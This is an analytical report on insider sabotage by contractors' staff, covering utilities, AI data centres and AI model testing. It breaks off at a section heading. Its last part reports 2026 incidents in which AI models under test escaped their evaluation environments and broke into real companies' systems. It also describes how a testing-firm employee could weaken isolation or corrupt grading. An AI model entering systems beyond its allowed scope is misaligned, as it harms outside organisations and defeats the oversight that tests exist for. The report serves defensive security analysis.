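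| Who the detector watches, and how | False flags a year | Chance of flagging the saboteur | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000, 1% false alarms a year | 50 | 90% | 1.8% |
| All 5,000, 1% false alarms a day | 12,500 | 90% | 0.007% |
| 200 with privileged access, 1% a year | 2 | 54% | 21% |
| All 5,000, 1% a year, independent second sign | 0.5 | 81% | 62% |
| All 5,000, 1% a day, independent second sign | 125 | 81% | 0.6% |
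| All 5,000, 1% a year, linked second sign | 15 | 81% | 5% |

The third row assumes a 60% chance that the saboteur is one of the 200. Narrowing the group helps only because these workers are more likely than others to be the saboteur. If the operator picked 200 workers at random, the share of correct flags would stay at 1.8%, and the operator would almost certainly miss the saboteur.

The last row assumes that 30% of the innocent people with the first sign also have the second. For example, a technician who moves to the night shift will open doors and log in at odd hours, producing two signs from one cause. A night-time entry and an unexplained change to a pump's settings are much closer to independent.

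### How detectors score on simulated data

Most researchers test detectors on simulated office logs from Carnegie Mellon's CERT group. The logs cover logins, files, email, web use and removable devices at an imaginary organisation, with scripted insiders among the staff.

Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, tested the second-sign idea on 252 of these simulated users over 501 days. A simpler system of rules caught every insider but raised about 80 false alarms a day, equivalent to more than half of all the ordinary days in the data. Requiring several kinds of evidence cut false alarms to about six a day. This stricter system caught 81% of the insiders, and 58% of the people it named were insiders.

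That 58% depends on a sample with a far higher share of insiders than a normal workforce. Judging by the scores, all 70 of the dataset's insiders were in the sample and made up more than a quarter of it. If so, the system flagged about 57 insiders and 42 of the 182 innocent users. With the same error rates and one saboteur among 5,000 workers, it would flag about 1,150 innocent people, and about one flag in 1,400 would be correct. Kausar and colleagues also wrongly describe CERT's data as real.

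Beadles and Cain used a larger CERT dataset with 99 insiders, ten of whom carried out sabotage involving a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. The detector scored a period of sabotage above an ordinary period 98% of the time. But its precision (the share of alerts that are right) averaged only 0.23 across looser and stricter thresholds. Restricting the exercise to short attacks raised this average to 0.81, though an operator can't know in advance how long an attack will last. Beadles and Cain also chose the weights in their score by what worked best on the test data, so the results are probably too favourable.

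Angdembay found that a high score partly reflects who the worker is. The model had to predict personal details, such as a user's place in the organisation and simulated personality, as well as behaviour, so someone with unusual details could look suspicious without doing anything unusual. When the score counted only behaviour, the chance that an insider's attack day outscored one of the same person's ordinary days rose from 68% to 85%.

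An analyst will want to know why the model flagged someone, but the explanations are fragile too. Researchers find the patterns inside the model that are most active on attack days, remove them, and compare the effect with that of a similar edit that leaves them in place. The result depends on how they measure similarity. In 33 of Angdembay's 34 runs, a fairly small change to that measure, chosen to be as unfavourable as possible, removed at least 58% of the difference between the two effects. An operator shouldn't give a contractor such an explanation as grounds for suspecting its employee.

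Overall accuracy can mislead even more. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) reports a test with 381 ordinary logs and four from insiders, and points out that a model could get a nearly perfect score (99%) by flagging nobody. Both language models in the test found all four insiders, but a detector that catches insiders only half the time would also find all four in about one test in 16.

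Better data is scarce. For *Chimera* (2025), five experts rated the realism of CERT's logs at 1.78 on average, against 4.25 for logs from TWOS, a competition in which real people played insiders. They gave 4.20 to the simulated dataset that the paper introduces, but the researchers had an interest in that comparison. *RedChronos* (2025) describes a rarer kind of test, on 10,000 alerts raised by existing security software at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Some of the company's staff worked on the study. The test can't show how many saboteurs the software missed, because it included only activity that the software had flagged.

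Scores on CERT's data can help researchers compare methods, but an operator can't use them to predict how many saboteurs a detector would catch at its site. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a detector trained at one company rarely transfers directly to another. Kausar and colleagues had the same problem with a classifier trained on emails from Enron, the failed energy company. On simulated emails from an operations department, it flagged nothing at its normal setting and everything at a looser one. The harmless messages included approved requests for vendor remote access and firmware updates, which are routine for a maintenance contractor. Retraining on the new kind of email largely solved the problem, but those emails were generated from templates. None of these studies tested a detector on the sabotage of pumps, breakers or cooling plant.

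### In time, or afterwards

Monitoring prevents damage only if the operator can notice the act, decide what it means and stop it before the saboteur finishes. Muneeb Akhter deleted 96 databases, one every 35 seconds on average. If he worked at a steady pace, an employer that took 15 minutes to notice and cut him off would have saved about 70 of them, while one that reviewed its alerts the next morning would have saved none.

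Public cases suggest that monitoring is useful mainly for providing evidence after sabotage. Prosecutors could use records to time the Akhter brothers' actions to the minute, but those records did not prevent the deletions. At Doel 4, even the investigation did not publicly establish who had drained the oil.

Monitoring has sometimes succeeded. The engineer who recorded Maroochy Shire's radio traffic helped end Vitek Boden's interference, though only after dozens of incidents. In the scenario from Weiland and colleagues, a new administrator found the contractor's hidden code before it ran. In both cases, someone had time to detect the sabotage because the saboteur either repeated it or prepared it well in advance. The record probably understates such successes, as it does for other controls.

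Software vendors have an interest in the figures they publish about their own products. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers judged 80.1% of 1,088 alerts from a Microsoft system to be correct. The share judged correct was lowest, at 72.9%, for the first stage of an attack, when a warning would be most useful. These figures cover attacks in general, and customers may not have graded a typical sample of alerts. They also don't measure how many attacks the system missed.

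Reducing false alarms can also delay real ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes that organisations wait before acting on a signal, because acting on every one is too expensive. Waiting may suit a case of slow theft but could be disastrous when someone is deleting databases. In a simulation by Kausar and colleagues, requiring more evidence nearly eliminated false alarms but raised the average time to a confirmed alert from about 20 simulation steps to 53.

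Kausar and colleagues recommend immediately blocking high-risk actions, or asking the user to prove their identity again, while the slower system gathers evidence. The base rate matters less here because a false alarm delays an innocent administrator by a few minutes instead of leading to an investigation. A company could require a colleague's approval for any command that deletes more than two databases. Operational technology needs more care, since a delay in closing a valve during an emergency could cause the damage the operator wants to prevent.

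### Records the watched person cannot alter

Many saboteurs with privileged access can also edit the logs. The simplest defence is to copy each entry immediately to a computer where the administrator has no account.

A hash chain can reveal changes to the original log. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. The hash of each entry *e*ₙ also covers the previous hash:

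*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

If somebody alters entry 500, its hash and all the later ones no longer match. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the operator needs to send the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't reach. If the operator does this every hour, the administrator can rewrite at most the past hour without leaving evidence. The chain shows that someone changed the log, but restoring the missing entries requires a separate copy.

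Neither method helps if the administrator switches off logging before he acts, so an alarm should go off whenever logs stop unexpectedly.

Outsourcing also splits the records between the operator and the contractor. Suppose a contractor's technician enters a data centre's cooling plant at 11 p.m. on a Sunday. The operator has the door record and the command log, while the contractor has the shift roster and the record of what he did on his company laptop. The door record looks normal to the operator because technicians often come at night, and the contractor doesn't know he is there. Only someone with both the door record and the roster would see that he wasn't scheduled to work.

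A contract can require the operator and the contractor to identify workers by the same number, set their clocks to the same time and keep records for the same period. The operator's door system could then send the contractor a worker's number and the time, and get back a yes or no on whether he is on shift, so the operator wouldn't need the whole roster. The contractor's administrators shouldn't be able to change that answer unnoticed, since one of them could be the saboteur.

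### Watching another firm's employees

An operator may usually record what happens at its own doors and on its own computers, but the law limits what it collects about the people who use them. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an operator that decides what to record about a contractor's employee must have a lawful reason, collect no more than it needs and tell him what it collects, even though it doesn't employ him. As with vetting, his consent is seldom a sound legal basis. A contractor that hands over its own records also needs a lawful reason.

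In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. The Romanian courts had not checked, among other things, whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring would go. An operator several contracts away from a worker can't assume that anyone has told him how he will be monitored, so it should notify him directly when it issues his badge.

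US federal law is generally more permissive about monitoring an organisation's own network, particularly when users agree to it at login. That agreement doesn't give the operator a right to search the contractor's laptop or the technician's own phone. American operators that use monitoring to direct or discipline another firm's staff may also strengthen an argument that they are a joint employer, with legal duties to those workers.

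### What colleagues notice

Coworkers can report things that logs don't record, such as a threat made in the canteen. In Keeney and colleagues' study, somebody else knew something about the plans or activities of 31% of the saboteurs, so reporting could have exposed at most that share. Coworkers can also give an analyst missing context, for example that a technician came in at night to cover for a friend.

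A contractor's employee may not know whom to tell. His own manager may worry about losing the client, and he may lose his job if he goes to the operator. The operator can help by giving everyone with a badge a way to report directly and by protecting those who use it, as aviation's confidential reporting schemes try to do.

According to *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Mitigation Guide for Critical Infrastructure*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, CISA's original guide named a climate of accountability and mutual respect as a way to encourage reporting. A report is still only a sign and can be a false alarm, because people may report a colleague for being foreign, awkward or a rival for promotion. CISA's *Insider Threat 101 Fact Sheet* (2024) warns against treating a formal grievance as an indication of an insider threat. If complaining about pay puts a technician on a watch list, he and his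 colleagues will stop complaining, and managers will lose the chance to fix the problem.

### Does surveillance breed grievance?

Strict monitoring meant to catch angry workers may make more workers angry. CERT researchers examined this problem in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016). The abstract of a related paper, *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction*, states that relying too heavily on rules and penalties can make insider threats worse. It recommends also giving people reasons to want the organisation to do well, through engaging work, support from the organisation and good relations with colleagues.

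The daily detector in the earlier example produces 12,500 false flags a year. If each one led to an accusatory interview, and one interview in 10,000 turned a loyal worker into a saboteur, the interviews would create more than one new saboteur a year. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, but even a low rate could cancel the detector's benefit.

Contractors' employees are particularly vulnerable to false alarms. An operator that doubts its own engineer has to deal with him fairly or face a dispute. If it mentions doubts about a contractor's technician, the contractor may replace him just to keep the client happy. If the doubts were mistaken, an innocent person loses his job and has a real grievance, perhaps before anyone has cancelled his access.

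The evidence for the objection is thin. *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* draws on three incidents and an exploratory survey of organisations, and a survey can't easily show whether strict controls cause discontent or follow from it. Supporters of positive incentives would also keep monitoring. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* presents these incentives as a complement to rules, monitoring and technical controls. Good records can also protect workers, since a technician blamed for a failed pump may be able to use them to show that he never touched it.

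The way an operator monitors contractors' employees probably matters more than whether it monitors them at all. Comparing a pump's settings with an approved copy is unlikely to offend anyone, but reading a technician's messages for signs of resentment may make him resentful. The operator can't raise the pay of another firm's technician, but it can tell him what it records, apply the same rules to its own staff, and check for a work order before asking him to explain his actions.

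## How exposed are AI data centres to sabotage by outsourced staff?

An AI data centre houses specialised processors that train AI models and run them for users. It needs the same kinds of pumps, switchgear and passwords as the sites already described, and outside firms look after much of it. Many of the people on site work for third parties, according to *People risks for owners* (2023), guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). The operator's own staff are often few, and they work alongside contractors' guards, cleaners and maintenance crews, as well as engineers whom customers send to look after their own machines.

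### Who works there, and for whom

The company that trains a model may own neither the processors nor the building. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes how AI developers rent large blocks of processors for four or five years from "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting them out. Often a large cloud company rents the capacity from a neocloud and resells it to the developer. If that neocloud leases space in another firm's building, and that firm hires a contractor whose technicians service the cooling pumps, there are four contracts between the developer and the contractor.

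The developer therefore depends on an operator it may never have dealt with directly. NPSA's *People risks for users* (2023) advises data-centre customers to seek assurance that the operator screens anyone who could reach their critical assets. That is sensible, but a customer separated from the operator by several contracts will find it hard to check that the screening takes place.

The usual jobs give very different kinds of access:

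| Who | Usual employer | Access | Worst plausible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Builders and commissioning crews** | Construction firms and equipment makers | The whole building before it opens, and the first settings of its controls | A hidden defect that causes an outage months later |
| **Power and cooling technicians** | Maintenance contractors | Switchgear, generators, pumps and the computers that control them | An outage or damaged equipment across a whole hall |
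| **Guards and cleaners** | Security and cleaning firms | Doors, and routes through much of the site | Damage to equipment, or letting in someone who means harm |
| **Hands-on technicians** | The building's owner or a staffing firm | Racks, cables and drives | Disconnected or damaged machines |
| **Hardware repairers** | Server manufacturers or their subcontractors | The inside of servers, spare parts and built-in software | Damaged machines, or machines that produce wrong results |
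| **Remote cloud administrators** | The cloud company or its contractor | Storage, job scheduling and the controls of many machines at once | A site-wide outage, lost data or silent corruption of a training run |

Some of these workers, especially the remote administrators, could also help steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

The jobs differ most in how many machines one person can affect. A hands-on technician works on a few machines at a time, whereas a remote administrator may control thousands. Servers usually have a baseboard management controller, a separate processor that lets an administrator restart the machine or replace its built-in software remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system, so security software running there may not detect what is done through it. Power and cooling technicians can also affect thousands of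 machines, because every machine in a hall depends on the same equipment.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names contractors among the insiders who could sabotage models and training data. NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, and the people who run them to a separate project, so most of the jobs in the table are largely outside its scope. Guo and Tomlinson also acknowledge that AI data centres lack established security standards of their own.

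### The price of a two-week stoppage

If somebody damaged the power or cooling plant badly enough to stop 100,000 processors for two weeks, a little less than the 17 days Chicago Center took to recover, the data centre would lose 33.6 million processor-hours. SemiAnalysis put the rent for an Nvidia H100, an older but still widely used AI processor, at $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract in March 2026. At that rate, the lost time would be worth about $79 million.

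The result depends heavily on the price used. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that Nebius, a neocloud, was raising its hourly prices for customers without a long contract from 1 October, to $4.50 for an H100 and $8.50 for the newer B200. The same two weeks would then cost about $151 million with H100s or $286 million with B200s. These are advertised prices, and a customer who wanted 100,000 processors would negotiate.

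These figures exclude repairs and the harm from releasing a model late, and they assume that every processor was in use. The developer also could not simply rent replacements. In March, SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked had too little capacity for a customer who wanted only 64 processors.

A stoppage is obvious, but a corrupted training run can go unnoticed. If nobody notices for three weeks, the developer may have to return to the last good checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and repeat three weeks of work. On 100,000 processors at $2.35 per processor per hour, that would cost about $118 million. It could cost more if the saboteur had also deleted or altered the older checkpoints.

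### Why fault counts cannot reveal intent

Large training runs are often interrupted even without sabotage. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 processors, and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run was interrupted nearly eight times a day, and at the same rate per processor, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 interruptions a day.

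Guo and Tomlinson likewise wrote in July 2026 that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. They don't give failure counts, so their description can't show whether individual processors have become more reliable since Meta's run.

If a contractor's technician had secretly caused one extra interruption a week during Meta's 54-day period, the total would have risen from 419 to about 427. Nobody would notice eight more, because if faults occur independently, the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 20 (√419). He would have had to cause about 41 interruptions, or three every four days, to push the total even two standard deviations above normal.

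The operator can learn much more by recording which component failed in which machine, and who last worked on it. At eight processors to a server, Meta's cluster would have had 2,048 servers. Suppose technicians service 20 of them a day, about 1%. If servicing has nothing to do with the faults, about four of the 419 should occur on servers serviced in the previous 24 hours. If the saboteur's eight extra faults all occur on such servers, the total will be about 12. The chance of 12 or more when the expected number is four is about one in 1,000.

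Even this can't establish intent, because a careless technician would produce the same pattern. A server that needed one repair is also more likely than average to need another, so a technician's repairs should be compared with other people's repairs to the same component. The component that failed often helps show whether the earlier repair was to blame. A worn-out memory chip probably has nothing to do with the technician who replaced a cable the day before, but a loose cable might. If the records show that someone opened a server without a work order, the operator should ask why, even if there have been few faults.

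An operator that applied the one-in-1,000 test to 100 innocent technicians would have about a 10% chance of suspecting at least one of them. The test also misses saboteurs whose damage takes weeks to appear, and those who work remotely and never touch the server.

Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a processor gets a calculation wrong and carries on. They write that many defective chips pass the manufacturers' tests, so wrong results have a common cause other than sabotage. Google looks for such faults by screening its hardware and adding checks in software. Repeating a sample of calculations on other machines would also catch some deliberate corruption, if the saboteur couldn't alter both sets of machines.

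### An accusation at ByteDance

A rare public case of alleged sabotage inside AI development involved an intern rather than a contractor's employee. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024. According to TechNode (2024), the company claimed he had tampered with code in a model-training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. ByteDance said Tian denied this and blamed another intern.

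ByteDance sued the former intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Companies in China rarely sue interns, especially for so much, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that a Beijing court had accepted the case by late November 2024. The court had not yet ruled, so ByteDance's claims were still allegations.

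The size of the damage is also unclear. ByteDance said the tampering affected a research project but no official project or other business. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that the company rejected rumours of losses in the millions of dollars involving thousands of processors. A company has reason to play down such an incident in public and to emphasise it in court, so neither the denial nor the $1.1 million claim is a reliable measure of the damage.

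If ByteDance is right, the case resembles the grievances in the Secret Service study, and the quality of Tian's work would not have raised suspicion. Yicai Global reported in December 2024 that a paper with Tian as first author had won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The case also suggests that a junior, temporary worker can disrupt training without going near the power supply if he can change the code that other people's work depends on. A contractor's programmer with the same permissions could do the same.

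### Escorts who could not follow the work

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China helped maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department required anyone handling data in these systems to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft therefore used "digital escorts", who were Americans with security clearances. An engineer in China described the job and sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's system.

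The engineers worked for Microsoft, while outside firms employed many of the escorts meant to supervise them, a reversal of the usual relationship between an operator and its contractors. One firm, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts who handled hundreds of requests a month. It advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but treated specific technical skills only as an advantage.

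A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system told ProPublica that escorts would have "no idea" if a script with an innocent name did something malicious. He added that such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that an escort at least provided a witness and a recording. A current escort thought a harmful update would certainly be discovered eventually, but couldn't say whether that would happen before it did damage.

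Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that an internal review called Lockbox checked whether requests were safe. A former vice-president who helped develop the scheme said audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. Insight Global said it assessed candidates' technical ability. ProPublica wrote that it is hard to know whether any of the engineers attacked a government system, so its reporting is evidence of weak supervision but not of sabotage.

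Within days of the report, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud systems, according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*. ProPublica reported that the department sent Microsoft a letter of concern and opened an investigation in August 2025. Microsoft had said it disclosed the arrangement to the government, but a security plan that ProPublica obtained didn't mention foreign engineers. In September the department banned suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

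Better records will help investigators after an incident. Banning staff in one country removes one source of danger, but doesn't by itself help an escort understand what other staff are doing.

These systems belonged to a government cloud, not to an AI developer, but the commercial pressure could easily be the same. A former Microsoft manager told ProPublica that hiring enough US citizens to do the maintenance directly would have made the service prohibitively expensive. If an AI developer asked its cloud provider to use only locally vetted engineers, the provider might raise the same objection.

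### RAND's five levels

Many discussions of AI security use five levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to withstand:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| **1** | Amateurs |
| **2** | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
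| **3** | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| **4** | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| **5** | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND first lists insiders as attackers at security level 3, but a state agency might also recruit one, so the higher levels need stronger controls on staff and contractors. RAND's immediate advice includes giving fewer people access to the model weights, setting up insider threat programmes and hiring outside teams to simulate attacks.

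The levels are poorly suited to measuring protection against sabotage, because RAND designed them around the theft of weights. A developer could encrypt its weights well enough to defeat a foreign intelligence service, and a cooling technician with no access to them could still set its work back two weeks through sabotage. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to research know-how, some of which a person can pick up from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. This makes the paper relevant to visiting contractors, but it too is mainly about secrecy.

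Other proposals explicitly include sabotage. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national programme to protect AI systems from theft, malicious modification and sabotage, with separate work on personnel and on facilities. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) also includes sophisticated insiders in its threat model.

### What the draft for level 5 asks of contractors

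*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from March 2026, is the most detailed attempt to specify the fifth level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, who wrote it, belong to a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels by how much access it gives to the most valuable models and the infrastructure that protects them. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Someone from the highest level must escort a supplier's technician continuously, and everything the technician does must be logged. Staff checks recur every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, compared with every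 five years at US nuclear plants. Prime contractors must pass the supply-chain security terms down to their subcontractors, and developers must look into suppliers as far as the fourth and fifth tiers.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to stop a determined state, because companies can't use government records and powers. They leave open whether developers will need government help, how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring is feasible under strict privacy laws such as those in California and Illinois.

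Two gaps matter particularly for sabotage by contractors' employees. First, the strictest rules apply to rooms that contain computers connected to the protected information, but generators and cooling plant may be elsewhere on the site. Second, the draft lists the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression as an open question. Similarly, the saboteur at Doel 4 damaged a turbine outside the nuclear part of the plant.

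The other gap, which ProPublica found at Microsoft, is that escorts may lack the technical knowledge to supervise the work. Even the highest clearance is evidence only of trustworthiness, so a cleared escort may not understand a coolant pump. An operator could pair the escort with an engineer from a maintenance firm other than the one doing the work.

### What developers have promised

Developers' published security commitments also focus on protecting model weights. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted its stricter ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. Its measures included two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems, but the standard excluded protection against sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND's security levels for models that reach particular capability thresholds, so it shares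 those levels' emphasis on theft.

Security chiefs and engineers from several AI companies helped with the level 5 draft in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy head of security and OpenAI's head of security by name, but say this doesn't imply endorsement. Their help shows that the companies take the subject seriously, but it doesn't commit them to meeting the standard. To address sabotage by contractors' employees, a promise would have to cover the firms that supply power, cooling and repairs, and set a deadline for those firms to report a departure.

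### Is there time to vet the builders?

A common objection to strict vetting is that AI data centres are built too quickly for it. NPSA acknowledges that firms often have to recruit contractors at short notice, and may skip screening for someone they expect to stay only briefly. At $2.35 an hour per processor, each week's delay in finishing a building for 100,000 processors costs about $39 million. According to SemiAnalysis, by March 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to open until August or September.

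Escorts can't solve the problem during construction. If each escort can watch five builders, a site with 3,000 builders needs 600 escorts, and all of them must be vetted, even though the reason given for using escorts was a lack of time for vetting.

The objection is much weaker once the building is running. Suppose each of the 47 daily interruptions on 100,000 processors required a two-hour visit by an outside repairer, with two cleared people present throughout. Those two-person watches would take 188 staff hours a day, or about 24 eight-hour shifts. At $100 an hour, they would cost about $6.9 million a year and pay for themselves if they prevented one $79 million stoppage every 11 years. The cost might be lower, because engineers can clear many interruptions without touching the machine.

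The need to build quickly also doesn't justify skipping measures that cause little delay. Checking a builder's face against his identity document takes minutes, and his badge can be set to expire on his last scheduled day. Most builders leave before the valuable models arrive, so the operator can replace every key, code and password at handover and have a different firm test the power and cooling. Those tests may still miss a hidden defect, so the operator should reserve its slowest and most thorough vetting for the few people whose work is hardest to inspect afterwards, such as the engineers who program the plant's controls.

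Thiergart and colleagues argue that developers need to plan secure buildings and hardware years in advance, because they can't add these features at short notice. For example, a wall between two power rooms costs little to include in the original design, but adding it later may require a shutdown.

Vetting people is easier to postpone than building a wall, and once postponed, it tends never to get done. NPSA warns that firms may keep renewing a contractor's temporary job until he has been there for years, with little or no further screening. An operator that lets an electrician start after a quick identity check could set a deadline for the full check and have his badge stop working if the check isn't finished by then.

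## How exposed is the testing of AI models to the outside firms that help run it?

Before releasing a model, developers test what it can do and how it behaves. If someone tampers with those tests, a developer can release a dangerous model even if its data centre is secure. Outside firms supply much of the evaluation infrastructure (test sets, isolated computing environments, scoring programs and staff). Their employees may never touch a server, as data-centre technicians do, but the developer relies on their results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

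### How developers test a model

The developer picks a version of the model, often the last one before release, and decides what to test, such as whether the model could carry out a cyberattack on its own. Someone then writes the tasks, which include questions with known answers and practical exercises on a small simulated network that normally has no connection to real systems. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model has to find information hidden on another machine.

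The model attempts the tasks, often many times. A program scores the tasks that have a definite right answer, and human graders judge the rest, for example by deciding whether a piece of advice would really help a criminal. Somebody then interprets the scores and writes a report.

Outside firms can do any of these jobs. Data-labelling companies recruit graders and specialist question writers, many of whom are freelancers. Other firms build the simulated networks, and non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research assess models independently. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that outside partners provide more varied environments than the company could build alone.

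Irregular, which tests models for several leading developers, typically runs thousands of simulations on at least two models within 48 to 72 hours, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. That schedule leaves little time to investigate an odd result or ask why somebody changed a setting.

### What a hostile employee could do

Sabotage of a test can harm the measurement, people outside the test, or both:

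| Part of the test | What a hostile employee could do | Who or what it harms first |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | Leak them, so that later models learn the answers | The measurement |
| **Human grading** | Mark harmful answers as harmless, or the reverse | The measurement |
| **Scoring** | Alter the scores | The measurement |
| **Isolated environment** | Weaken the isolation | Outsiders whose systems the model can then reach |
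| **Model with reduced safeguards** | Use it for an attack of their own | The target of the attack |
| **Final report** | Leave out a finding | The measurement |

If a model has been trained on leaked answers to a test of dangerous knowledge, it looks more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add safeguards it doesn't need. If the test measures good behaviour, such as refusing to help a poisoner, the same leak makes the model look safer than it is. This is worse because the developer may release the model without enough safeguards.

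Testers often receive a model without some of the safeguards in the public version, because the developer wants to measure what the underlying model can do. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious insider could use unrestricted models for their own purposes. The article is mainly about developers' own staff, but an employee of a testing firm with access to the same model could do this too.

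Data-labelling firms have not always protected their clients' material well. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of the largest, kept thousands of pages of documents about projects for clients such as Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped its users from sharing files publicly. This was carelessness, not sabotage, but a saboteur who could edit a shared grading guide could affect the marks that hundreds of graders give by changing one sentence about what counts as a harmful answer.

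### The breaches of 2026

A series of errors in 2026 is the clearest evidence of how much depends on outside testers. None of the companies involved has alleged that anyone acted on purpose.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for anything similar. Anthropic found six runs in which its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. All six used environments from Irregular. Three other developers later reported breaches during Irregular's tests:

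| Developer | Date of disclosure | Real systems entered | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 30 July | Three organisations | A misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access |
| **OpenAI** | 4 August | One website | A misconfiguration in the testing environment |
| **Meta** | 5 August | One company's online service | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| **Google** | 18 September | Three companies | Irregular's misconfiguration |

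The third column adds up to eight victims, but the true number is probably lower, since Irregular reports that models from several customers targeted the same website.

Anthropic reports that in the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another case, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google said its incidents caused no damage. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that this was why Google had not thought them worth disclosing.

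The victims had no contract with Irregular or the developers and no say in how the tests ran, much as the airlines had no say in who entered Chicago Center's equipment room. The errors also damaged the measurements. If a model spends a run attacking a real company instead of the simulated one, its score doesn't measure how well it would have done in the exercise.

### Who configured what

Irregular built the test environments and, for the scenario it describes in detail, invented the company that the models were supposed to attack. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data. Irregular says it normally checks that no real organisation uses a fictional company's name, but in this case it missed a little-known website. The environment also had internet access, which Irregular says was unintentional.

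Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and ran them without the filters that normally block misuse. It attributes the mismatch between the prompt and the actual setup to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and acknowledges that both companies missed chances to prevent the breaches. They could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs during the tests or read more of the transcripts afterwards.

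OpenAI (2026) likewise reports that its models had been told they had no internet access, and attributes the connection to a misconfiguration in the testing environment. Meta directly blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for letting its model reach the internet, according to News' *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026). Irregular replied that the breach involved no sophisticated attack and that it had no unresolved issues.

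These statements agree that internet access was on in Irregular's environment when the developers thought it was off. They don't establish who chose the setting or what each developer had asked for. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that they had not always done this clearly enough.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that an outsider couldn't verify anything in Irregular's account. The account doesn't give the number of incidents or their dates. The criticism is largely fair. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents, each in a different scenario. But The Record is wrong that Irregular didn't say whether it had notified the affected outsiders, at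 least going by the published text of the account, which says they were told.

An engineer who left the connection open to cause harm would have produced the same setting, and probably the same damage, as one who misread a request. The incidents are therefore useful evidence about sabotage, although none of them was sabotage. They show that one setting at a contractor can affect companies that have never heard of that contractor.

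### Why nobody noticed for three months

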